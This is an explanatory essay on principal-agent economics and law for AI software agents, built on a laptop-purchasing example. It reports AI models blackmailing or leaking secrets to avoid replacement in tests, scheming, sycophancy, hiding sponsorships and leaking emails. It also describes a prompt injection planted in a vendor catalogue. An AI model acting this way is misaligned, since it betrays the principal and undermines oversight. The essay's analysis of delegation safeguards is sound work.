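# Holding Software Agents to Their Principals: Hiring, Contracts and Penalties for Unfaithful Execution

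## What it means for software to act for a principal

A software agent is a program that acts for a person or organisation, called the principal, and has some discretion over how it does so. Most such programs today run on a large language model connected to tools that let it send messages, search websites or place orders. Economists and lawyers used these terms long before any program could negotiate. A director, for example, acts as agent for a company, and a lawyer for a client. Principals who hire human agents rely partly on contracts, which often penalise disobedience. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists have not settled whether such penalties have any effect when the agent is a program, or who would have to bear them.

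A firm that needs 100 laptops by a fixed date might hire a purchasing agent from an agency, meaning a business or platform that supplies software agents for a fee. The firm gives the agent a tactic, which is a course of action with limits. The agent must open at $800 a laptop, raise the offer by at most $20 a round, stop at $950 and never reveal the deadline. The firm and the agency sign an agent contract, which sets out the task, the agent's authority, the agency's fee, the checks that the firm may run and any penalties, which are losses that the contract imposes when the firm finds a breach. The program does not sign the contract, and American common law does not currently count it as an agent. As *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) notes, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard digest of that law, classes programs as instruments of the people who use them.

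Faithful execution means carrying out the tactic as instructed, within the authority given, and in the principal's interest wherever the tactic leaves room. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that bargain on a person's behalf, counts a negotiation as a faithful success only if the agent reaches an agreement within its mandate when such an agreement is possible, reaches none when it is not, and commits no breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. By that standard, an agent fails if it buys the laptops at $900 after the deadline, but succeeds if it returns with nothing because every seller held out for $1,000. A single measure, such as confidentiality, is not enough to establish faithfulness. An agent can keep every secret and still give way on price under pressure, as *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out, and an agent that refuses every request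 never leaks anything.

### What delegation costs

The standard vocabulary for these problems comes from *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), a paper about managers and shareholders. It defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages someone to perform a service and gives them some authority to make decisions. Jensen and Meckling argued that if both sides pursue their own advantage, the agent will not always act in the principal's best interests, and nobody can remove this divergence without cost.

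Part of the difficulty is moral hazard, the risk that an agent acts against the principal's interest because the principal cannot see its actions. Suppose the purchasing agent reports a price of $920. The invoice would look the same whether the agent raised its offer from $800 in six steps of $20, as the tactic allows, jumped to $920 in one message, or told the seller when the laptops had to arrive.

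Adverse selection is the risk of hiring a poor agent because the principal cannot judge its quality beforehand. The agency may know how often its agent gives in under pressure, while the firm sees only a sales page. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) retell the classic example of the used-car market in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a defective one stop paying extra for soundness, so the sellers of sound cars leave the market. Agencies with good negotiators could leave for the same reason. Kolt already sees both problems in AI agents, since a user can rarely tell in advance whether a generic assistant can handle a specialised business task, or afterwards whether it handled the task well.

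Jensen and Meckling sorted the resulting costs into three, all of which the laptop firm would meet:

- Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to keep the agent in line. An employee who reads the negotiation transcript is one. The authors also counted budget limits and operating rules as monitoring, so the $950 ceiling and the $20 step belong here too.
- Bonding costs are what the agent's side spends to guarantee good conduct, or to guarantee compensation if the guarantee fails. The agency might build a filter that stops any message containing the deadline, or deposit $5,000 that the firm keeps if the date gets out.
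- Residual loss is the divergence that remains after sensible monitoring and bonding. If the seller would have taken $870 and the agent settled at $900, the firm lost $3,000 on 100 laptops although the agent broke no limit.

Spending more on monitoring should shrink the residual loss, and Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, write that trade-off down. Let *a* be the share of an agent's actions that go out without human review, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* the rate at which errors spread through later unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is then

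T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa).

Setting the slope to zero gives a* = (c − h)/(2βh), the share of actions left unreviewed that minimizes cost, provided it falls between 0 and 1. If β is 1.5 and harm is 80 per cent of the cost of a review, the principal should leave about 8 per cent of actions unreviewed. If harm exceeds the cost of a review, the principal should review every action. The paper presents this as the shape of the problem and acknowledges that nobody has estimated the parameters for a real deployment.

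### Four causes of unfaithful execution

Now suppose the firm does read the transcript and finds that the agent opened at $800 and offered $950 in the next round. The firm can show a breach but does not know why it happened, and how useful a penalty would be depends heavily on the cause.

The agency may profit from unfaithful execution. Perhaps the seller pays it a commission, which creates a conflict of interest. Billing can create a less obvious one. Many suppliers charge by the token, the small unit of text that a language model processes, and *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) describes billing by computational effort as a source of severe moral hazard. In the paper's model, the agent chooses which language model to run and how many tokens to use, under a contract with a single adjustable rate between 0 and 1. When that rate crosses a certain threshold, the agent's best choice switches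 from one language model to another. So under the wrong terms, an agency could profit most by running a language model that the firm would never have picked. Penalties work most directly on this motive, because the agency has revenue to lose and has reason to stop once the expected penalty outweighs the gain.

Sometimes the problem is that the instructions are incomplete. The laptop tactic doesn't specify whether $940 with a three-year warranty beats $900 without one, or whether saying "we would like to close this month" counts as revealing the deadline. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of an agent that is told to resolve support tickets quickly and closes them unresolved. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a similar gap with a human agent, whose principal wants a package sent overnight but names no carrier, which leaves the choice to the agent. Under agency law, the agent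 is expected to interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes to ask for clarification. A penalty works poorly in these cases because the firm cannot point to a term that anyone broke. It could give the agency a reason to build agents that ask before they guess, but the firm has to do most of the work of fixing the instructions.

A third party can also manipulate the agent. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a manufacturer's procurement agent has authority to place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. A vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies, pays 20 per cent above the market price and repeats the order forty times before the monthly review. The technique is real, and security researchers call it prompt injection. A laptop seller could plant a similar instruction for purchasing agents to state their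 delivery date. The seller would be at fault, but the firm could penalise the seller only if it could trace the text and had some claim against its author. The agency is easier to penalise. It gained nothing from the trick, but it is the party that can make the agent harder to fool, and a penalty would give it a reason to try.

The last possibility is that the model has dispositions of its own. Training may have inclined it to please whoever it is talking to, which in a negotiation is the seller. Kolt cites research in which models flattered, deceived and strategically withheld information. The claim that models acquire goals, such as avoiding replacement, is more disputed. The agency can respond to a penalty for such behavior by testing models, switching to another or demanding a better one from the developer, which is often a different company. The penalty then has to go through more steps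 to reach the developer, and someone at each step must be able to pass the loss on.

These causes overlap. A sycophantic model is presumably easier to manipulate, and an agency that runs a weak model to save money may get one that is easy to deceive.

### Does the economic model fit a program?

In all four cases, any effect a penalty has comes through people and companies. Researchers disagree about whether the economic model should treat the program itself as a party with something to lose.

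On one side, Darapaneni and colleagues write that an artificial agent "has no interests of its own", so the classical source of divergence, a manager who prefers leisure or a larger empire, is missing. But the principal still cannot specify the objective completely, lacks some of the information the agent has, and sees outcomes without the reasoning behind them. These gaps cause residual loss even without a conflict of interest. They conclude that incentive pay would have no effect and that the principal must rely on monitoring and built-in constraints.

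Kolt reaches a similar conclusion from law. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programmers chose. An agent could be programmed to care about its own resources, but Kolt cites Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Kolt adds that agents often fail because they lack competence, not motivation. A penalty cannot make a program more competent, though it might persuade an agency to supply one that can do the task.

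Rauba and colleagues disagree. They argue that a system of several agents is a principal-agent problem whenever the agents have information the principal lacks and goals that conflict with the principal's. Their main case is a language model that hands subtasks to other language models, but they also include human principals. The first condition seems hard to deny. A subagent works from its own limited window of text, its internal computation is difficult to interpret, and its stated reasoning may not match what produced the answer. Reading everything would also defeat the purpose of delegating.

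The argument depends more on the conflict of goals, but the evidence for it is weaker. The paper cites tests, reported by Anthropic in 2025, in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. It also draws on the wider literature on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the principal does not share, and restates it in economic terms. A model that acts against its principal now and hides it is a case of moral hazard, while one that behaves well until it is trusted and deployed, and then changes course, is a case of adverse selection.

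Those tests were simulations that put models under threat of replacement or gave them a goal at odds with their employer's. They show that such behaviour can occur, but provide little evidence of how often it would occur in an ordinary purchase of laptops, which need not involve either pressure. Even a model with goals of its own may be indifferent to a fine. Rauba and colleagues explain incentive pay with a mine owner who cannot watch a worker. Hard work yields $2,000 of gold two times in three, and idling does so one time in three; otherwise the yield is $500. On a flat wage, the worker idles and the owner expects $1,000. Because the worker wants the money, a $100 bonus for the larger find leads the worker to choose hard work, which raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

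The paper answers the objection that language models are not rational actors by arguing that developers train them to optimise objective functions, which makes the assumption of rationality more natural for models than for people. That reply seems too quick. The training objective probably never included a deduction from the agency's fee, and training is usually over by the time the agent starts to bargain. The paper also concedes that "contract" is ill-defined between a person and a language model, and suggests treating deployment as the moment of signing.

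Two papers take a middle position. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) holds that an agent can diverge from its principal without psychological self-interest, and measures the loss against the agent's mandate rather than task success alone. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, also claims no feelings or needs for agents. He sets three conditions for an incentive to be real for a program: the principal can set it and the agent can observe it when deciding, it depends on verified results, and it changes what the agent can do or obtain. A stern sentence in a prompt does not meet the first two. In 240 runs with two models and 60 checkable tasks, incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Changing the resources the agent received raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 0.60 to 1.00, at 4.8 times the cost.

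The null result for wording is useful, although 240 runs could be too few to detect a small effect. The gain from resources is weaker evidence for incentives than it looks, because a program with more computing power can do better without responding to any reward. An experiment would have to show that the agent changes its behavior because of what it could gain or lose later.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter to the laptop firm, because the firm contracted with the agency, and nobody doubts that the agency wants money.

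### The order of the work

The firm's tasks come in a rough order. It first has to make sure that the agent works for it alone, because an agent that also serves the seller has two sets of instructions to follow. It then has to choose an agency without being able to see inside the product, and write the tactic so that an outsider could tell from the record whether the agent kept to it. The size of the penalty matters little until the firm has done this. The firm must also decide what the agent owes if it openly withdraws from a commitment, and whether to let rivals see the contract. Next, it has to work out whom a court would hold liable and for how much, and whether a deposit or a reputation could be effective where a lawsuit would not. It can then test whether the agent, or the agency behind it, behaves differently when the penalty changes. If neither does, or if the harm would exceed what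 the agency could pay, the firm has to block the breach before it happens.

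## Giving each agent one principal

The laptop firm wants a purchasing agent that works for it and for nobody else on the deal. In mathematical terms, the link between agents and principals should be a partial function, which gives each input at most one output and may give some inputs none. Write A for the set of agents and P for the set of principals. Then

f : A ⇀ P,

where f(a) is the principal of agent a, and f(a) is undefined while nobody has hired a. The firm can have one agent that collects quotes and another that bargains, because two agents may share a principal. But no agent can have both the firm and the seller as its principal. Hirings end, so f changes over time. An agent that bargains for the firm in May could bargain for the seller in June without breaking the rule, although the firm would want to know what the agent still remembers.

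The rule prevents some disputes. If the seller tells the agent to state its delivery date, the agent has no duty to obey, because the seller is a counterparty. If the agent reveals the date anyway, it is the firm that can claim a breach and receive any penalty. If an agent served both sides, it could breach one contract by keeping the other, and each side could claim a penalty for conduct the other had ordered.

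Cheong, Hua and colleagues note in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the American Restatement of Agency allows a human agent to serve several principals if all of them give informed consent. The strict one-principal rule forbids this even with consent, which would seem to rule out a mediator or a shared scheduling assistant. Two firms can still share an agent by setting up a joint body that gives the instructions and holds the claim.

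Researchers assume the one-principal rule more often than they state it. *Multi-Principal Competition for an Exclusive Agent* (2026) states explicitly that the agent can accept at most one contract and works for a single principal, an arrangement economists call exclusive agency. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for coordinating agents that belong to different people, assumes the rule when it discusses "Alice's agent and Bob's agent". It calls a system multi-principal if two or more independent principals each have at least one agent and none has authority over the others' agents. The last condition would be hard to meet if Alice and Bob shared an agent, so the definition comes close to the rule without stating it.

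An older formal account explicitly allows sharing. d'Inverno and Luck's *Development and Application of a Formal Agent Framework* defines an agent as any object that serves a goal, so an office table becomes an agent when someone stands a computer on it. If a colleague is already using the table to prop open a door, a newcomer can persuade her to release it, override her goal, or add a second goal so that they share the table. Prompt injection looks a lot like overriding the goal. d'Inverno and Luck warn that when several parties use the same object directly, none of them has complete control, and one party's action can spoil another's plans. They therefore distinguish a relation called ownership. A party owns an agent if that party comes before the agent in every chain of engagements in which the agent appears. An owner can change what the agent does without disrupting anyone else's use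 of it, which is the position the laptop firm wants.

### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies how principals fare when every agent has exactly one principal. Each principal also has exactly one agent, so the pairing is stricter than the partial function. Only the agents can act, and their moves in the game determine both their own payoffs and a separate set of payoffs for the principals.

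In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront, minus 3 or 2 respectively if both cars choose the same road. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3, although splitting up would have given them an average of 4. The cars have failed to cooperate. A car can also fail its own passenger, who may have preferred the sea view, and the authors call this a failure of control. They split both kinds of failure into alignment, which concerns what the agents want, and capability, which concerns how well they pursue it. That gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

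- Individual alignment (IA) compares an agent's preferences with its principal's after rescaling both. It is 1 if the two have identical preferences and 0 if their preferences are opposite.
- Individual capability is how far the agent gets from its worst available reply towards its best, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment (CA) measures how close the agents' preferences are to one another, by comparing each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about their joint welfare.
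- Collective capability (CC) measures how far the agents get beyond the worst outcome that could result if each looked after itself, towards the best they could reach together.

The main theorem puts a ceiling on how far the principals' average payoff can fall short of the best possible:

shortfall ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

There are n pairs, m̂ᵢ is the size of principal i's payoffs, and K is a constant that depends on the method of rescaling. The agents' best possible average payoff is w*. In the worst equilibrium, they get w₀ if they play flawlessly and w_ε if they make mistakes, and r* converts their payoffs into the principals'. The first term is the loss from misaligned agents, and the bracket adds the loss from individual mistakes to the loss from poor cooperation. The remainder R can be made zero if all the agents have the same preferences,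 or if every agent's payoffs are in the same proportion to its principal's.

Perfect control is therefore not enough. It is possible to construct a game in which each agent is perfectly aligned and fully capable, yet the only equilibrium loses almost everything there was to gain. Adding perfect cooperation guarantees only that no principal could do better without another doing worse. It doesn't guarantee the highest total for the principals, because an aligned agent ranks outcomes as its principal does but may not weigh them as strongly. If a hospital urgently needs the last 100 laptops and an office would merely like them, their agents might treat the two needs as equal.

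In simulations with small random games, the principals' average payoff rose with each of the four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability. The proposed explanation is that coordination is easy when a game has only about ten outcomes, so the ranking may not hold in larger games.

The laptop firm needs to read these results with care, because the average includes the seller. A dollar off the price moves from the seller to the firm and leaves the average unchanged if both value a dollar equally. The firm mainly pays for control, meaning an agent that shares its goals and is good at achieving them. Cooperation between the agents matters for terms that could suit both sides, such as a delivery slot. The theorem covers only one-to-one pairings, and others are left to future work, so it gives no guarantee for an agent that serves the firm and the seller at once.

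### Two principals and one agent

When several principals contract with the same agent, economists call it common agency. In the version used by *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026), each principal offers the agent a contract, and the agent chooses whatever maximises its total expected payment minus its costs, without regard to loyalty to any one principal.

Suppose the seller would accept $870 a laptop and the firm's ceiling is $950. The firm pays the agency 10 per cent of whatever the agent saves below the ceiling. The seller quietly offers the agency 20 per cent of whatever it gets above $870. For 100 laptops, and with the same bargaining effort either way, the two extremes look like this:

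| | Settle at $870 | Settle at $950 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's fee to the agency | $800 | $0 |
| Seller's commission to the agency | $0 | $1,600 |
| Agency's total income | $800 | $1,600 |
| Firm's total cost, including the fee | $87,800 | $95,000 |
| Seller's income after commission | $87,000 | $93,400 |

For every extra dollar on the price, the agency loses 10 cents from the firm and gains 20 cents from the seller, so it does best with an agent that goes straight to $950. The firm loses $7,200. It could win the agency back by offering 21 per cent, but the fee would then be $1,680, more than double the original, and the seller could raise its offer again. Each side gains or loses a full dollar for every dollar on the price, so most of the benefit of a bidding war would go to the agency.

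A price of $950 also complies with the tactic. If the agent reached it in steps of $20 and kept the deadline secret, the firm could check every limit it had set and find no breach. The firm can enforce a clause that forbids the agency to take money from the seller, because a payment record can prove the breach whatever price the agent reached.

The seller can still cover the agency's cost of breaching. In *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, only the agent's total income has to stay above zero, so the agent may pay one principal with money from another. The price rise is worth $8,000 to the seller. The agency needs $800 of that to replace its lost fee, which leaves up to $7,200 to cover a penalty. A penalty below $7,200 would not stop a determined seller, even if the firm were certain to collect it.

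Sharing an agent doesn't always harm the principals. *Multi-Principal Competition for an Exclusive Agent* cites a result by Bernheim and Whinston that competing risk-neutral principals may in effect collude through a common agent without communicating. Small buyers might gain from this by bargaining through one agent, though their suppliers could do the same at the buyers' expense. But a buyer and a seller negotiating a single price have little to gain from colluding with each other.

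The rule limits each program to one principal, but in this example the money goes to the agency that runs the program. An agency could run one copy of its software for the firm and another for the seller, so that each copy has exactly one principal, and still be paid by both. For the rule to protect the firm, the contract has to restrict what the agency earns from the deal as well as whom the agent serves.

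### When an agent hires another agent

Agents can also pass work on to other agents. Kolt notes in *Governing AI Agents* that AutoGPT, an early agent, could already create further agents to help with a task. Suppose the purchasing agent hires a search agent to find sellers with 100 laptops in stock. The purchasing agent passes on the delivery date so that the search agent can filter the results, but leaves out the instruction to keep the date secret. The search agent then reveals the date to forty sellers by asking whether they can deliver by that day.

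If the purchasing agent counts as the principal of the agent it hired, no agent in this story has two principals. *MPAC* would allow this, since it defines principals to include automated systems with delegated authority. Each agent also did what its principal asked, but the firm still lost its secret. The firm may not find out, because in the systems that Rauba and colleagues describe, the delegating agent sees its subagents' output and combines it into one result, which here would be a shortlist of sellers. The ownership relation doesn't help much either. The firm comes before the search agent in the chain, but d'Inverno and Luck require every agent in a chain to share the original goal, and the search agent received only part of it.

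Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, simulated this kind of loss. A client instructs a wealth manager, who instructs an AI system. They separate this from common agency, in which the principals are on an equal footing, because the manager owes duties to the client. They also assume that the AI system has no interests of its own. The total loss then splits into three parts:

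F(a⁰) − F(aˣ) = [F(a⁰) − F(aᴰ)] + [F(aᴰ) − F(aᵀ)] + [F(aᵀ) − F(aˣ)].

F scores a recommendation against the mandate that the client and manager originally agreed on. The best recommendation is a⁰ given full information, aᴰ given what the client disclosed, and aᵀ given what the manager passed on. The system actually issued aˣ. The brackets therefore measure the losses from disclosure, translation and execution.

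The team wrote four client mandates with two versions of each, which made eight cases. An optimiser with complete instructions chose correctly in all eight. They then damaged the instructions on purpose:

- With the client's liabilities left out, two recommendations gave the client too little ready money.
- With the manager's costs and staffing left out, two recommendations needed more supervision than the manager could provide.
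- With the weight on the client's interests cut to 0.35, from agreed values between 0.85 and 0.98, four recommendations changed. All four still satisfied every constraint in the original mandate.

The optimiser followed its instructions perfectly each time, so the execution loss was zero and a penalty on the system for disobedience would never have applied. The wrong weight looks hardest to detect, because someone who checked the recommendations only against the constraints would have passed them all.

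Even with the agreed weights, the optimiser picked a more expensive level of service than the client's best option in six of the eight cases. By the study's measure, this cost the client between €1,178 and €2,264, while the manager gained between €3,062 and €10,381. This wasn't a breach, because the manager's interests were part of the agreed objective, but it shows how someone in the middle of a chain can become a second beneficiary. The clients and their preferences were invented, so the counts don't show how often such losses occur in practice. The same split between client and manager should carry over to other chains, because it follows from simple arithmetic.

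Better software can't recover all the information lost as instructions are passed along. Kurz and colleagues prove that if two clients need different portfolios but the system receives identical information about them, no rule can guarantee the best choice for both, so somebody has to ask a question. In the laptop case, the search agent could not have determined that the date was secret unless it asked or the purchasing agent told it.

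*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, explains that when a human agent appoints a subagent, agency law requires the subagent to put the first principal's interests above the appointing agent's and to be personally liable to that principal. The paper argues that a program can't reliably meet either requirement. The firm can get some of the same protection by contract if it makes the agency answerable for every agent further down the chain and requires that each one receive the firm's limits word for word.

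### Developers, platforms and tool providers

Even an agent that hires nobody takes direction from several parties. Cheong and colleagues list the model's trainer, the company that hosts it, the developer of the surrounding software, the providers of the tools it calls, and the user, who sees little of what the others have put in. They conclude that nobody can say for certain who the principal is, and that an agent under so many influences cannot give anyone undivided loyalty.

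The paper cites recent tests by other researchers to support this. Wu and colleagues tested 23 language models, and most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Shapira and colleagues found agents that disclosed 124 emails, some with bank details and medical records, after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. In one case an agent recognised that it should consult its owner about an outsider's request, but complied without doing so.

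In *Of Models and Tin Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) report an early experiment in which a shopping chatbot's prompt gave it two principals. The prompt told the chatbot to act in its customers' best interests and also to represent Shell Oil, which it described, hypothetically, as committed to fossil fuels and profit. A customer with $50,000 preferred an electric car. The shop offered a Tesla for $40,000 and a petrol Porsche for $50,000. The researchers varied who would see the chatbot's explanation and ran each condition 30 times at two randomness settings.

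GPT-4 bought the Porsche almost every time in seven of the eight combinations. In the other, neither party would see the explanation, and it chose the Tesla in 7 of 30 runs. GPT-3.5's choice depended more on whether Shell would see the explanation. It bought the Porsche in 62 to 77 per cent of recorded choices if Shell would see it, depending on the condition, and in 0 to 9 per cent if Shell would not. Both models are long out of date, so the results are of historical interest. The prompt also described Shell's values at far greater length than the customer's wishes, and some GPT-3.5 runs produced no usable choice. Still, in half of the conditions the customer would have seen only the chatbot's choice, with no sign that it was also working for an oil company, and a customer today could be in the same position.

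A control condition in the same study points to a difficulty with the rule. The chatbot represented OpenAI and its ethical guidelines, and the customer asked for a Nazi propaganda film or, failing that, a romantic comedy. Both models picked the comedy in every recorded run, a kind of disobedience many people would welcome. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues more generally that an agent with undivided loyalty to its user would have to lack safeguards and would carry out illegal or harmful orders.

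But a company can restrict an agent without becoming its principal. A lawyer who may not forge evidence for a client still works for that client. A company acts as a principal when it gives the agent a goal to pursue on the company's behalf, rather than only removing options. In the film test, OpenAI's guidelines mostly removed options, while the Shell prompt gave the agent a goal. The distinction is not always clear, because a platform could remove every rival's laptop from the search results and call this a filter, with the same effect as an instruction to favour its own. A workable version of the rule would therefore let one party set the agent's goals and let others impose limits, provided they disclose those limits to the principal.

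Cheong and colleagues are right that current agents often fall short of even this version. But their argument doesn't show that a firm should give up on it, because some of the influences they list are commercial choices that an agency could change if a customer insisted.

### Checks for the principal

The firm can find out a good deal before it lets the agent bargain with a real seller:

- Ask the agency who pays it when a deal closes, and have it promise in the contract to accept nothing from sellers. An agency that hides a commission will presumably also lie about it, so the firm should reserve the right to inspect payment records.
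- Ask whether the seller uses the same agency. If it does, find out whether the two copies of the agent share memory, login details or human staff.
- Ask which instructions the developer and the platform have placed above the firm's own. The agency may refuse to show the text. It could still state in writing that none of them favours a product or a supplier.
- Run a trial purchase with two identical laptops, the dearer one from a supplier with commercial ties to the platform. Repeat it with the order and the names swapped. An agent that keeps choosing the dearer laptop may be serving someone else's goal, or may just be bad at shopping, and the firm should not hire it in either case.
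- Have someone outside the firm send the agent an urgent request for the delivery date during the trial. The agent should refuse or refer the request to the firm.
- Get a list of the other agents that the purchasing agent can hire, and read the instructions that the last one in the chain receives. If the ban on revealing the deadline is missing there, the chain has already lost part of the tactic.
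- Withdraw the agent's authority halfway through the trial. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* defines a mandate as a record that the principal creates by its own act of authorisation and can revoke. If the agent or anything it hired carries on, the firm does not yet control it.

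## Hiring an agent from an agency

Before the laptop firm can run any of those checks, it has to find an agency. Hiring usually means announcing the task, collecting bids, choosing a bidder and agreeing terms. By 1980, computer scientists had a procedure for most of these steps, in which the bidders were machines on one network and received no payment.

### The contract net

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described how computers could share out the parts of a large problem. A computer with a task to hand out acts as the manager, and the computer that carries it out acts as the contractor. In Smith's example, a network maps vehicle traffic over a wide area. A manager that can process signals but has no sensors broadcasts an announcement with four parts:

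- a short description of the task, with the manager's position
- the conditions for bidding, which here are having a sensor and being in the right area
- the facts that a bid must contain, which here are the bidder's position and the name and type of each sensor
- the deadline for bids

Each computer with sensors ranks the announcements by distance and bids to the nearest manager shortly before the deadline. In the example, the bidder lists three sensors, and the manager's award names the two it should use. Managers and bidders choose each other, and a contractor can split up its task and hire others by the same procedure.

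The firm could copy most of this. In its announcement, it might describe a purchase of about 100 laptops, exclude agencies that take money from sellers, and ask each bidder to name its fee and the language model it runs. Smith kept announcements brief to save message traffic, but the firm has a stronger reason to do so, because every losing agency will have read the announcement and one of them may bargain for a seller next month. The $950 ceiling and the delivery date belong in the award, which only the winner sees.

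The firm can't rely on the trust that the contract net assumes between manager and bidder. In *Formalising the Contract Net as a Goal-Directed System*, d'Inverno and Luck (1996) restated the procedure in a formal language. Their contract consists of a task, a manager and a contractor, with no fee or penalty. The manager awards the contract to the bid it rates highest. By definition, a bid lists only abilities that the bidder has, so false bids cannot occur in their model. That assumption is reasonable if one organisation built all the machines, but an agency selling to strangers can claim abilities its agents lack.

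### Bidders with their own interests

In *An overview of incentive contracting*, Kraus (1996) asked what a manager should do if contractors care about their own payoff, decide how hard to work and know things the manager does not. She adapted contracts from economics for automated agents designed to maximise a payoff that rises with money and falls with effort.

The manager sees only the outcome, so it promises a reward rᵢ for each possible outcome qᵢ. If neither side minds risk, the manager chooses the rewards and a target effort e to maximise

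Σ p(qᵢ | e)(qᵢ − rᵢ),

where p(qᵢ | e) is the chance of an outcome given the effort. The rewards have to meet two conditions. The contractor must expect at least as much as it could earn elsewhere, or it will refuse the job. It must also expect no more from any other level of effort, or it will take the job and do something else.

In one of Kraus's examples, a robot (the contractor) collects rubbish for another company's robot (the manager). The rubbish turns out to be worth 8 or 10. High effort costs the contractor 2 and yields 10 seven times in eight, while low effort costs 1 and yields 10 one time in four. The contractor could earn 1 by turning the job down. The best contract pays 1.25 if the rubbish is worth 8 and 3.25 if it is worth 10. The contractor's expected net gain is then 1 from high effort and 0.75 from low effort, so it chooses high effort, and the manager keeps 6.75 in either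 case. With a flat payment, the contractor would choose low effort, and the manager's expected gain would be at most 6.5.

This contract leaves all the risk with the contractor. Kraus cites a proof that monitoring adds nothing here if the contractor is indifferent to risk, because the rewards already make it bear the full consequences of its effort. A contractor that dislikes risk would demand extra pay for carrying it, and in that case monitoring can help. A small agency with one large client probably dislikes risk.

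To deal with private information, the firm can use a different tool, a menu of contracts. Suppose a strong agency expects to save the firm $8,000 below the ceiling and a weak one expects to save $3,000. Supervising the purchase costs either of them $500. If the firm offers 10 per cent of the saving, the strong agency expects $800 and bids, while the weak one expects $300 and stays away. If the firm adds the option of a flat $600, the weak agency takes that and the strong one still prefers the commission, so each agency's choice reveals its quality. Kraus relies on the revelation principle, a general result that for any contract that leads the contractor to lie about its type, another gives the contractor the same outcome with no reason to lie. The firm can therefore restrict its search to menus under which agencies reveal their types truthfully.

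This works only if the manager keeps its word. Once an agency picks the flat fee, the manager knows the agency is weak and would like to send it away or offer it less. An agency that expects this has no reason to reveal anything. Even when bidders compete, the manager has to pay for honesty. In Kraus's account, if a mediocre bidder becomes more likely to win, better bidders have more reason to pose as mediocre, and the manager has to raise their rewards to prevent it.

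Repeated hiring gives the manager another option. Suppose the firm buys laptops every month and knows what a diligent agent should save on average. The firm keeps a running total of the shortfall and switches permanently to less generous terms once the total passes a tolerance, which grows more slowly than the number of purchases. If the tolerance is well chosen, a diligent contractor will very rarely trigger the switch through bad luck, but one that persistently slacks will eventually trigger it. The scheme needs many purchases, so it would not help with a single order of 100 laptops.

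### Choosing a model and a token budget

In an agent built on a language model, what Kraus calls effort includes which model the agency chooses and how many tokens it lets the model use to think before replying to a seller. The firm can't see either choice, or a commission from the seller.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* models the two technical choices together. The agency has a cheap model L and a dearer, more capable model H. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens x and then levels off:

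q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx)).

M is the highest accuracy, in per cent, that the model can reach, and k is how fast it gets there. The principal pays a share α of the value of the result, so the agency earns αq(x) − cx and the principal keeps (1 − α)q(x), where c is the cost of a token divided by what one point of accuracy is worth to the principal.

For a given model, the agency adds tokens until the next one costs as much as it brings in. This gives

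x* = (1/k) ln(α/τ), where τ = c/(Mk).

If the share is below τ, the agency spends nothing on that model. Above τ, its profit is

U(α) = M[α − τ − τ ln(α/τ)].

The agency calculates this for both models and uses the one with the higher profit. If L has the lower τ, it becomes worth running first as the share rises, and the agency switches to H only at a threshold θ, where the two profits are equal. If H is too expensive, θ is above 1 and no share makes the agency switch. If H has the lower τ, the agency uses it from the start.

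The principal then chooses the share α to pay the agency. If it could dictate the model, it would pay √τ. But it has to pay at least θ to get H, even where √τ is smaller, because the agency would otherwise run L. So it compares the best it can do by paying θ or more with the best it can do by paying less. Models that reason at length also use tokens before they produce any correct answers. This adds a fixed cost to each model, which raises the threshold if both need the same number of start-up tokens.

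The paper fitted these curves to small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on school-competition mathematics (MATH) and a multiple-choice test across many subjects (MMLU-Pro). On MATH, accuracy levelled off at 50 per cent for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and at 82 per cent for one with 3 billion, which cost four times as much per token. The predicted threshold was a share of 0.367. By the paper's formulas, accuracy is about 47 per cent just below that share and about 70 per cent just above it. If the principal could dictate the larger model, it would pay a share of only 0.23. Paying 0.37 is still worthwhile, because it leaves the principal with about 45 points of value, compared with 37 if it accepts the smaller model on the best terms available.

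To test whether an agent would find the threshold without knowing the formulas, the researchers trained a bandit algorithm, which tries options and increasingly picks those that have earned high profits. In each of 2,000 rounds, it received a random share, chose a model and one of 21 token budgets, and earned its profit on 16 questions. The table compares the share at which it switched with the share at which it should have.

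| Cheaper and dearer model | MATH, predicted | MATH, learned | MMLU-Pro, predicted | MMLU-Pro, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B and 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 | 0.339 | 0.286 |
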